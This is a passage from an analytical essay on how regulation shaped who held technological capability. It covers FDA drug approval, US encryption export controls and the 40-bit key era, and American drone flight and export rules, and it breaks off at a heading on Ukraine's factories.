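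A regulator can therefore favour large companies without being corrupt or intending to. The finding also agrees with Rogers's results on medical devices, where the companies with the least FDA experience responded most when approval became easier. The drug study could still be missing much of the effect, because it begins when a company submits a drug for approval and so leaves out small firms that ran out of money during trials.

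### Can approval help a small company?

Approval may also make a drug easier to sell. Seidman describes a market in which patients rely on doctors, doctors rely largely on information from manufacturers, and neither can readily check it. In Latin America, where rules were looser, manufacturers made broader claims for their drugs and gave less information about hazards than they did in the United States. Doctors who cannot easily check such claims have good reason to stay with familiar brands. FDA approval gives them some assurance that does not depend on the seller's name, which ought to help an unknown company more than a famous one.

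Doctors had reason to distrust many of the drugs already on sale. The 1962 law also made the FDA assess whether those drugs were effective, and the agency says that thousands of prescription products later left the market or got new labels. One company offered no well-controlled studies to support its products containing citrus bioflavonoids. It lost its approvals and took its case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled in 1973. The FDA's count can't be compared directly with Peltzman's 10%, because Peltzman counted new compounds, while the FDA counted individual products, several of which may contain the same ingredient, and included those that only needed a new label.

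It is doubtful that approval increased demand. Peltzman found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962, and attributed this to the restrictions on what companies could claim. Doctors may also have become more cautious after thalidomide, in which case demand might have fallen further without the law.

The threat of lawsuits can partly replace approval in keeping products safe. Rogers found no increase in severe adverse events after the FDA relaxed its rules for certain established devices. Rogers's summary for the Cato Institute adds that safety improved most at larger firms, which have more to lose in court. A small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying damages, so the threat of a lawsuit may be a weaker reason to trust its product, and approval may be worth more to the firm.

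### Start-ups, and licences from China

Premarket approval was still in force when small companies became important again. Genentech, founded in 1976, used gene splicing to make human insulin and licensed the method to the large drug company Eli Lilly, which won FDA approval for the product in 1982. In a 2010 study, Robert Kneller traced the inventors of 252 drugs that the FDA approved from 1998 to 2007. Established pharmaceutical companies discovered 58% of them and biotechnology companies 18%. The other 24% came from universities, which passed most of these discoveries to biotechnology companies.

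Licensing lets a small company innovate without paying the full cost of approval. It can take a compound through animal tests, and perhaps the first human trials, then sell the rights to a larger company that has the money for the remaining trials and experience with the FDA. This works best when several large companies are bidding, because a single buyer may offer less than the research cost. Discovery has therefore spread across more companies than late trials and sales have, so whether drug capability counts as concentrated depends on the stage measured.

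Several other things changed at about the same time. Gene splicing opened a field in which the old companies had no head start, venture capital became easier to get, and a 1980 law let universities own patents on federally funded inventions. The 1962 amendments may still have affected concentration, but the reversal shows that an approval requirement need not keep innovation concentrated once companies can trade unfinished drugs.

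Large companies now buy many of these unfinished drugs from China. In November 2024 Merck agreed to pay $588 million upfront for an experimental cancer antibody from LaNova, a company in Shanghai. In May 2025 Pfizer agreed to pay $1.25 billion upfront for rights to a similar antibody from 3SBio, in Shenyang.

Looser rules explain at most part of this, although it looks like the relocation of the 1970s. Since 2018 a company in China has been able to begin a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. That was a great improvement on the earlier Chinese system, but it is still longer than the American waiting period of 30 days. Chinese hospitals can run some early studies without the drug regulator's permission, which saves time. Lower costs, quick recruitment of patients and years of public investment probably matter as well.

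American rules on selling drugs still influence where later trials take place. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug from Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent, because the main trial had enrolled patients only in China. A company can discover a drug in Shanghai and test it there first, but usually needs a broader trial before it can sell the drug to Americans.

### Did companies withhold drugs that worked?

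The model of a developer's decision predicted that companies would seldom finish developing a drug and then withhold it from sale. The 12 American discoveries that were on sale in Britain but not in the United States in 1972–74 fit that prediction. Most American patients could not get these drugs, but the companies that owned them were selling them wherever they could.

Some withholding does occur for commercial reasons. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated in 2021 that between 5% and 7% of the drug company acquisitions in their data were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer ended a smaller company's competing project to protect its own sales. Approval law may make this strategy more attractive, since a rival that has to start again faces years of trials, but the motive would exist without the law.

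Other shelved compounds are hard to study. Of the 867 drugs that Carpenter and colleagues first identified, the FDA had not approved 324 by September 2000. The law forbids the agency to acknowledge a pending application, so outsiders often can't tell whether a drug failed or its owner lost interest. A company may drop a promising treatment for a rare disease because sales would never repay the cost of testing it. Patients may lose a useful medicine that way, but the company isn't withholding a drug it knows to work, because nobody can know that without the trials.

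## Did export controls on encryption keep the lead in state agencies?

The model of a developer's decision predicted that owners would probably withhold code-breaking methods, and intelligence agencies did keep important discoveries about encryption to themselves for years. Export controls probably had little to do with that, because the agencies had their own reasons for secrecy and few other people wanted encryption. The controls mattered more once businesses began to want it, because they slowed the spread of strong encryption to ordinary users at home and abroad. They did not stop outside researchers from catching up.

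### How far ahead were the agencies?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, the NSA held most American knowledge of encryption. The National Research Council describes a small commercial market and a more advanced body of secret techniques used mainly by soldiers, diplomats and spies. Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, recalls in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) that the only early buyers outside government were drug dealers. With so little demand, a company with an excellent cipher would have sold few copies even without export controls.

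Two discoveries are dated well enough to measure the agencies' lead, and one is public-key encryption. In older systems the sender and receiver use the same key, so they have to share it in advance, for example by courier. Giving every pair in a group of n people its own key takes n(n − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for a thousand people. Public-key encryption gives each person two linked keys, one published and one private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the matching private key will unscramble it.

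James Ellis thought of public-key encryption at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* traces the idea to a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, which an eavesdropper could not do. The two parties needed no shared secret because the receiver took part in the scrambling. In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could in principle be encrypted in a similar way, using tables far too large to build. His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied a practical method in 1973, which relied on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. It was essentially the RSA system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman later devised at MIT. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a simple way for two people to agree on a shared key over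 an open line.

The GCHQ dates in the table come from Ellis, and the public ones from van Oorschot, in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*.

| Step | At GCHQ | Among public researchers | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | May 1975 | 5 years 4 months |
| A working method based on prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
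| Agreeing on a key over an open line | After January 1974; written up in August 1976 | May 1976 | Less than 2½ years |

According to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, GCHQ did not make its work on public-key encryption public until 1997. But the agencies probably gained little from being first. GCHQ was several years ahead in knowledge but hardly ahead in working equipment. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the first military device to use public-key encryption, the STU-III, did not appear until the 1980s. An army can send keys down its fixed chain of command, at some expense. Businesses that deal with strangers can't, so public-key encryption was worth more to them, and they did not yet have it.

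The other discovery, differential cryptanalysis, is a way of breaking ciphers, and those who knew of it used it at once. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds, each of which mixes in part of the key and passes the result through a set of lookup tables. An attacker trying to follow one message through the rounds soon loses track, because each round adds unknown key bits.

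A differential attack follows two messages that differ in a known way. Both are mixed with the same key bits, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them, leaving only the difference going into the tables. The tables turn some differences into others more often than chance. In one DES table, for example, one input difference can produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and one of those eight occurs a quarter of the time. By comparing enough pairs of messages, the attacker can work out the key.

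*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that the IBM team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the cipher's tables to resist it. The precaution worked well, since even the best published version of the attack requires the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. After discussions with the NSA, IBM did not publish its design reasons, because doing so would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and would have reduced the American advantage over other countries. Public researchers began to use parts of the method in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990, about 16 years after IBM had it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed it furthest, report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that they learned of IBM's head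 start only shortly before their book went to the publisher.

Neither lead depended on an export rule. Ellis explains that cryptography, unlike most sciences, is most valuable when possible adversaries know least about it, and Coppersmith says IBM stayed silent for national security reasons. Historians know about both leads only because outsiders caught up and the original discoverers later spoke, so the typical lead may have been longer than these dates suggest.

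### Attempts to restrain research

In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption and a method of key exchange. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine, although it accepted that the two had worked without access to secret material.

The following July, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers, that articles and conference talks on cryptography could break the law on arms exports. His letter gave only a home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. Inman denied that the agency was trying to suppress research and, as Wallerstein notes, cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

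Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. The lawyer warned Hellman that the university would pay for his defence but could not pay a fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also thought Stanford could defend a professor more easily than a student. Hellman therefore gave the talks for two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, at a symposium in October 1977 while they stood on the stage. The government took no action.

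The secrecy order on George Davida's patent application lasted only months. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell, and the Patent Office lifted that one in October 1978. Inman, the NSA's director, then sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. The NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

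That left the voluntary system, in which authors sent papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. Davida, who sat on the committee that proposed the system, was the only member to vote against it, partly because he feared it would become compulsory. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through before anyone could stop it. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the agency had asked for few changes and that there seemed to be no lasting chill on academic research. The council described the system as still in effect, although Inman remembers it falling apart after about a decade, as uses for cryptography multiplied.

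The NSA could also influence the field through research funding, because it reviewed relevant proposals to the National Science Foundation. It approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the internal history, Rivest had worded the proposal so generally that reviewers "did not spot the threat". RSA's inventors then offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope to MIT, and about 7,000 people asked for it. When Adleman applied for a grant, the NSA offered to fund his work in the foundation's place. He protested, fearing that the work would become secret, and the foundation funded it.

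As the model predicts for an algorithm, publication put the key ideas within reach of almost everyone, including foreign governments.

### The export rules and the 40-bit key

Diffie and Landau (2000) argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that after failing to limit research, officials soon realised they could still control products, and used export law to limit what people deployed.

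Until 1983 every export of encryption needed its own licence from the State Department, which treated encryption as a munition. Unlike the Commerce Department, which had 120 days to decide on ordinary goods with military uses, the State Department could take as long as it liked. It also did not have to consider, as Commerce did, whether foreigners could buy something equivalent elsewhere. It could refuse on general grounds of national interest, and companies could not appeal to a court. A munitions licence also had to name the customer, which was awkward for software companies that sold through dealers and often did not know who the final buyers were.

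In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on an easier way to export mass-market programs. The programs had to encrypt data with one of two algorithms from RSA Data Security, using a 40-bit key. If a program used public-key encryption to exchange keys, the number that method relied on could be at most 512 bits long. The State Department checked compliance by sending the program's maker a key and some test data, then comparing the encrypted output with the correct result.

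A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer can try them all. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to decrypt an order form that someone had sent to the browser company Netscape in "secure" mode, which took eight days. The following January, an MIT undergraduate did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed a full search takes 15 days and an average one takes half as long. By January 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service, someone had broken a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours.

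Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every possible key. The student's computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in DES, and there were far too many 128-bit keys for anyone to search. Even so, a network of nearly 100,000 personal computers broke a 56-bit key in just over 22 hours before the decade ended.

The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The limit did not suit the NSA perfectly. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the agency could not have broken each message in time to decide, and its storage would have filled with messages that might be worthless.

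The rules had exceptions. Banks could get much stronger encryption, and officials generally approved it for American companies' foreign offices too. So strong American encryption did go abroad, but mostly to large organisations.

### One weak version for everyone

Netscape sold Americans a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption, as the law allowed. But it limited the version on its website to encryption weak enough to export, because foreigners could download it. Most American users chose the download because it was more convenient, and got the weaker protection. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. Domestic customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many not to.

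Writing a second version of a program costs little compared with marketing, supporting and maintaining both. A program that runs on 50 kinds of computer already needs a great deal of support, and a separate domestic version with stronger encryption would double it. The two versions would also have to communicate with each other, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker one. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so few were willing to give up exports or pay for two versions. A domestic version was worthwhile only if enough Americans would pay extra for security, and in the mid-1990s not many would.

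Some companies removed more cryptography from their products than the law required. One told the National Research Council that it had taken all of it out of a product, including functions for checking users' identities, which were exempt from the strictest controls. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking identities on a network, also removed its cryptographic code.

The algorithms were public, and anyone determined enough could buy or build a strong product. But an agency that reads other people's messages benefits when those people use weak encryption, whatever they know about strong encryption. The export rules could therefore protect the NSA's ability to intercept messages even while its lead in mathematical knowledge was shrinking. The single-developer model leaves out this effect because, in that model, a capability's value depends on what its owner has, not on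 how poorly others defend themselves.

### Did the controls slow encryption's spread?

The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography around the world. More than half of world sales of information technology came from the United States, and the controls limited exports of American products with encryption. Foreign companies had not filled the gap. Many sold separate encryption programs, which tend to go unused, but very few built encryption into the word processors, browsers and operating systems that people used every day.

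Limits on American software could not affect the major powers, which designed their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable for practical purposes. American firms could also avoid the rules legally by selling a program without encryption to a foreign firm, which would add the encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security announced a partnership with the Chinese government in which Chinese scientists would develop new encryption software. In its final chapter, the National Research Council concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge".

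The evidence does not show how much of the slow uptake the controls caused. Most Americans did not use encryption either, though the law allowed them to. Inman also thought that in the years after 1977 strong systems existed but hardly anyone outside governments wanted them. But the United States is a poor comparison for the rest of the world, because the export rules had weakened American products too. The National Research Council thought that both the controls and a general lack of interest in security contributed.

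Critics of the controls preferred to count products. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count and found 865 products, 546 of them foreign. The table also includes a 1997 count by the company Trusted Information Systems, as reported by the Congressional Research Service.

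| Survey | Foreign products | American products | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Information Systems, 1997 | 656 | 963 | 41% |
| George Washington University, 1999 | 805 | – | – |
| Schneier and colleagues, 2016 | 546 | 304 | 63% |

The 865 products in the 2016 survey came from 587 organisations, so by then no small group of companies controlled the supply. The survey found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products. Fifteen of the products had no identifiable country.

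Schneier and colleagues think the 1999 survey showed that export restrictions on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". A count of products cannot show that, because it leaves out how many products there would have been without the rules and how many people used each one. Algeria's only entry in 2016 is a free programming tool, and it counts as much as a program with millions of users. The controls might even have increased the number of foreign products, if foreign companies were serving customers whom American companies had to refuse.

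Product quality is another gap. The National Research Council examined brochures and manuals for foreign products listed in earlier editions of the 1997 survey and found basic mistakes, including a British program that accepted a one-character key. American products were not necessarily better. A reviewer with no training in cryptography took less than two hours to open files protected by four of eight popular American programs.

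Foreign producers' share of encryption products rose from 41% to 63% after the government relaxed the rules in 2000. If the controls had been helping those producers, one might expect their share to have fallen. But the two surveys used different methods, and the 2016 one began with suggestions from readers of Schneier's blog, so the rise is only slight evidence against the idea that the controls drove the industry abroad. Surveys of products also can't measure the gap between public cryptography and whatever the agencies have in secret.

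### From 1996 to 2000, and the weaknesses left behind

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery" within two years, so that a third party would hold a spare key that police could obtain. In 1998 the government dropped this requirement for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger ones to insurers, medical users and some online shops. From January 2000, companies could export products with keys of any length to most buyers after a single technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. In October 2000 the government relaxed the rules further for exports to 23 countries, including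 the members of the European Union.

Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the retreat. Online shopping had created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore. Programmers around the world were writing free software together and could add encryption to it outside the United States. The government also wanted to buy cheap commercial products and needed them to be secure. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued in court that the Constitution protected the right to publish encryption code online. He won twice before the new rules allowed the government to have the case set aside. European governments had also learned more about ECHELON, an American-led surveillance network, and were less willing to cooperate.

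Strong encryption became common after 2000, but the growth of the internet had both led the government to relax the rules and increased demand for encryption products. The timing alone can't separate the effect of the relaxed rules from that of higher demand.

Fifteen years after the export restrictions were repealed, many web servers and browsers still included weak "export-grade" ciphers for compatibility with old software. This left Americans exposed to attack, although the restrictions had been meant for foreigners. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which someone who could tamper with a connection tricked both ends into using a 512-bit RSA key, the size that the 1992 rules had allowed. Two months later David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues described a similar attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). After a week of calculations for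 one widely used 512-bit number, they could break an individual connection that relied on it in about a minute. Logjam worked on 7% of the million most popular websites that offered encrypted connections.

### The discoveries of late 2026

In 1974 IBM found a powerful attack and kept it quiet after talking to the NSA. In late 2026 AI companies were publishing results that people would once have expected from an intelligence agency. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an older form of the system (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, November 2026). One lets an attacker get around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking many keys together.

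On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported that an internal Claude model had found the results (*AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, December 2026). Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger.

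A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the two American standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

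Anthropic released the results, but the model that found them was internal. Anyone can now check the proofs or build on them, as with the RSA report of 1977, but readers do not gain the ability to produce more such results. Publication therefore spreads capability less completely than it did when the discoverers were a few academics with pencils and computers much like everyone else's.

In the same week, US officials cited other, unpublished discoveries when they urged a faster switch to encryption that can resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work and concerned cryptography now in use. American officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials in both countries evidently know of the findings, but that does not show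 whether an agency, a company or a university made them, or who else has them.

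## Did limits on drone flights and exports favour armed forces and foreign makers?

Americans could use encryption freely at home, but their use of drones was restricted. From 2007 an American company could design, build and sell drones, but in most cases it could not fly them outdoors for business. A separate international agreement limited exports of large drones, the kind that armed forces use. The flight rules delayed business use and pushed some testing abroad, but they explain little of China's lead in civilian drones, which critics blame on them. Critics also blame the export limits for the loss of the armed drone market to China and Turkey. Those limits probably did reduce American firms' sales, though price and American foreign policy mattered too.

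### Who could fly

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, treated drones differently depending on who flew them. Its *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007) said that nobody could fly one without specific authority. Public bodies, including the armed forces, could apply for a certificate covering their operations, and the Defense Department could vouch for the safety of its own aircraft. Hobbyists only had to follow guidance from 1981, which advised them to stay below 400 feet and away from spectators. A company needed an airworthiness certificate, as it would for any other aircraft, and the FAA was issuing only experimental ones. It had granted five, for research, market surveys or crew training, and the holders could not fly for payment. Public bodies had received more than 50 certificates in two years.

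A hobbyist could therefore photograph a field from a small drone, while a business that did the same for a farmer broke the rules. The policy also restricted research, because testing an aircraft means flying it. Applicants for an experimental certificate had to specify the area and the number or duration of flights, and the FAA could inspect the site. Design work still continued, and the FAA counted about 50 companies, universities and government organisations working on some 155 designs.

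The armed forces were far ahead in using drones, with more than 700 in Iraq alone. The model of a developer's decision predicts such a lead when the state is exempt from a rule that applies to everyone else. But the military would have led under almost any civilian flight rule. The FAA itself attributed the surge in demand to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Predator, the best-known American military drone, had been flying since the 1990s.

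In 2012 Congress allowed exemptions for low-risk flights and told the FAA to write general rules by September 2015. The first exemptions went to six film and television companies in September 2014. *Analysis of U.S. Drone Exemptions 2014-2015* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2016) counted 2,732 exemptions by the end of 2015. By then the FAA was granting more than 300 a month, up from fewer than ten in 2014, and still had a backlog of several thousand requests. Exempted operators also needed a licence to fly crewed aircraft, which required at least 20 hours of flight time, and the training taught them little about drones.

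The general rule, Part 107, took effect in August 2016, almost a year late. It followed about seven years of a near-ban on business flights and two years of case-by-case permission. It replaced the pilot's licence with a written test, and the FAA estimated that qualifying would cost $150. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) lists research and development among the permitted uses. Drones had to weigh less than 55 pounds and stay within the operator's sight, normally below 400 feet and in daylight. Operators could apply for waivers, and AIN's *FAA Issues 76 Waivers as Part 107 Drone Rule Takes Effect* (2016) reports that the FAA granted 76 on the first day, mostly for night flights.

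### Amazon goes abroad to test

Amazon's experience is the clearest evidence that the rules moved research. In July 2014 the company asked the FAA for permission to test delivery drones outdoors near its Seattle laboratory. In its petition, which the FAA attached to *Exemption No. 11290* (2015), Amazon complained that it could fly only indoors or in other countries, while hobbyists and makers of model aircraft flew similar machines outside every day. Amazon could have sought an experimental certificate for each design, but it was already testing its eighth and ninth generations of drone and thought repeated applications would be an unreasonable burden.

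By December 2014 Amazon was testing drones in the United Kingdom, according to Business Insider's *Amazon To Feds*, and was threatening to move more research abroad. The FAA approved one prototype the following March. Less than a week later, Amazon vice president Paul Misener told senators that the prototype was already obsolete. The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon blasts FAA for taking too long to approve US drones* quotes his testimony that no other country had made Amazon wait more than one or two months. Misener was lobbying, but the FAA's own dates support his complaint about delay, since nine months passed between the petition and the exemption of April 2015. The exemption covered only one type of drone, flown in daylight within sight of a licensed pilot, and a new type needed a new petition or an amendment.

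The Guardian reported in March 2015 that Amazon was also testing in British Columbia, near the American border. In December 2016, the company made its first delivery to a customer, near Cambridge, England. As drug companies had done with early trials, Amazon moved its tests abroad and kept a laboratory at home. The move was partly temporary, as Amazon had cut much of its British drone team by 2021 and began delivering to customers in California and Texas in 2022.

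### Did the flight rules give DJI the market?

DJI, a company founded in Shenzhen in 2006, dominated the civilian market before Part 107 existed. The table combines figures from Fortune (2015), Gettinger and Holland Michel, DRONELIFE and DroneXL (2021). These figures measure different things, so together they don't show a single trend.

| Year | What the source counted | DJI's share |
|---|---|---|
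| 2015 | Consumer drone market | About 70% |
| 2014–15 | Aircraft listed in FAA exemptions | 66% (3,967 of 6,026) |
| 2020 | Drones in a ranking based on US registrations | 76% |
| 2021 | Commercial market | 54% |
| 2021 | Consumer market | More than 94% |

The flight rules applied to operators whatever the brand of drone, so an American surveyor who could not legally fly a drone made in California could not legally fly one made in Shenzhen either. The rules might still have hurt American makers more if those makers relied more on business customers or outdoor tests in the United States. But most of the demand was for hobby drones, which Americans could buy and fly throughout. ABI Research's *Drones Taking Flight in Commercial and Industrial Markets* (2024) puts consumer drones at 98% of shipments in 2018, two years after Part 107. Shipment counts understate the value of commercial drones,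 which cost more, but they leave little doubt that the consumer market was where a manufacturer could gain experience and scale.

3D Robotics of Berkeley, California, was the American company with the best chance, and it failed in that legal hobby market. It released its Solo drone in April 2015. A Forbes investigation, quoted by Open Electronics, blamed missed deadlines, faulty components and competition from DJI, which cut prices and released new models quickly. 3D Robotics spent almost $100 million of investors' money and laid off more than 150 people, according to Adafruit's *Behind The Crash Of 3D Robotics, North America’s Most Promising Drone Company* (2016). In the remarks reproduced in DIY Drones' *3DR's Rise and Fall*, the company's chief executive, Chris Anderson, called the competition "just brutal" and did not blame the FAA. He thought a Silicon Valley company should make software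 and leave hardware to the Chinese. 3D Robotics then turned to mapping construction sites, a business that the new flight rules made easier.

Robohub's *Why DJI is succeeding in making and selling drones and 3DR didn't* (2016) points out that DJI had capital, skilled staff and nearby suppliers. DJI also improved its products quickly. zhangxinyue (2024) describes several versions of its Phantom drone between 2013 and 2016, with better flight, cameras and obstacle avoidance. Robohub lists other companies that failed to win much of the camera drone market, including the French company Parrot and the Chinese companies Yuneec and Autel. American flight rules can't explain why DJI beat its Chinese competitors.

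DJI's lead was also smaller in the commercial market than in the consumer market, the opposite of what one would expect if restrictions on business flights had been the main cause of Chinese dominance. Some of the difference may come from customers who avoided Chinese drones for security reasons. A survey reported by DroneDJ found that Chinese makers' share of commercial sales fell from 77% to 64% in 2021, while American makers gained nine points to reach 16%. American makers were still far behind five years after the flight rules had loosened. DJI's early sales may have given it an advantage that later reform could not undo, but it had won most of those sales in a market that was also open to American makers.

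The flight rules may have hindered the United States more in services that need long flights, such as parcel delivery and pipeline inspection. Flights beyond the operator's sight still generally need individual permission. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the FAA proposed a general rule for them in August 2025, 11 months late. The final version is due by 7 December 2026 and was still under White House review on 3 December. One disputed provision of the proposal would sometimes require a crewed aircraft to yield to a drone if the aircraft does not broadcast its position.

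The American government has also begun to restrict the drones themselves. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, put nearly all foreign-made drones and critical components on a list of security risks. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they cannot enter the American market unless the FCC had already authorised them or a defence or homeland security official grants a waiver. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Moves to Block New Foreign-Made Drone Approvals* lists American dependence on foreign factories among the FCC's reasons. DJI is also on a Pentagon list that bars defence contracts. Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, report that an appeals court ordered a new look at DJI's listing in August. If American makers do better now, it will be hard to tell whether looser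 flight rules or protection from imports helped them.

### The missile agreement and armed drones

The limits on exporting large military drones come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, who apply its guidelines through their own export laws. The strictest group, Category I, covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 km. Members agree to a "strong presumption" that they will refuse such exports, but they may build and fly the same drones themselves without restriction.

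A drone that can fly 300 km with a smaller load falls into Category II, and each government decides case by case whether to allow its export. Officials have to consider whether a drone could lift more by carrying less fuel, so a low advertised payload is not enough to place it in Category II. Even so, many export models stay below the payload threshold.

| Drone | Maker's country | Advertised payload | Country's relation to the regime |
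|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | United States | About 1,700 kg | Founding member |
| Wing Loong II | China | 480 kg | Not a member; has promised to respect the guidelines |
| Heron TP-XP | Israel | 450 kg | Not a member; follows the guidelines |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Turkey | 150 kg | Member since 1997 |

Israel designed the Heron TP-XP, an export version of a larger drone, to fit under the limit. The limit therefore influenced what companies built as well as whom they sold it to.

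Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, according to the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann. Another 18 countries acquired them from 2011 to 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. China delivered about 280 combat drones to 17 countries in the decade to early 2023, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, while the United States delivered 12, to Britain and France. Turkey has since overtaken China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes about 65% of armed-drone sales since 2018 to Turkey, 26% to China and 8% to the United States.

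Israel is harder to classify. It accounted for about 60% of the world's drone exports from 1985 to 2014, but most were surveillance drones. Until 2022, Israel's military censor barred the Israeli press from reporting that the country's forces used armed drones, so public records may leave out some sales.

Individual purchases suggest that American export limits helped foreign drone makers. Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought armed drones from China, and the United States had turned down requests from several of them. Turkey also wanted armed American drones, but it met opposition in Congress and invested in its own. American production did not move abroad, however. General Atomics kept building the Reaper in California while foreign companies supplied customers it could not.

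The missile agreement is only part of the explanation. The TB2 is far below the Category I threshold, so an American company could have offered something similar under the looser rules, but none had a comparable drone at about $5 million, a fraction of the price of a Reaper. The US government also refused some sales because of concerns about human rights or the regional balance of power, and might have refused them without any agreement. The Chinese drones were not always good substitutes either. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, and American inspectors found that Iraq could keep only one of its own fully working.

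In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that advanced military drones are hard to develop and depend on satellite links, bases and trained staff, which most countries lack. On that view, the early American lead owed more to industrial experience than to export control. The spread of the TB2 suggests that they underestimated how useful a simpler drone could be, but their argument still holds for aircraft like the Reaper, which few countries have matched.

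The United States has loosened its reading of the agreement in stages. In 2015 it set conditions under which allies could buy armed drones, and in 2018 it let manufacturers sell some directly to foreign governments. In July 2020 it decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II, so the Reaper no longer faced a presumption of refusal. In September 2025 it began to review sales of such drones as it would sales of fighter aircraft. India agreed to buy 31 armed drones of the Reaper family in 2024, but the American share of sales since 2018 is still small. Buyers who could get a cheaper drone elsewhere did not quickly return when the rules were loosened, and large arms deals take years.

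### Ukraine's factories

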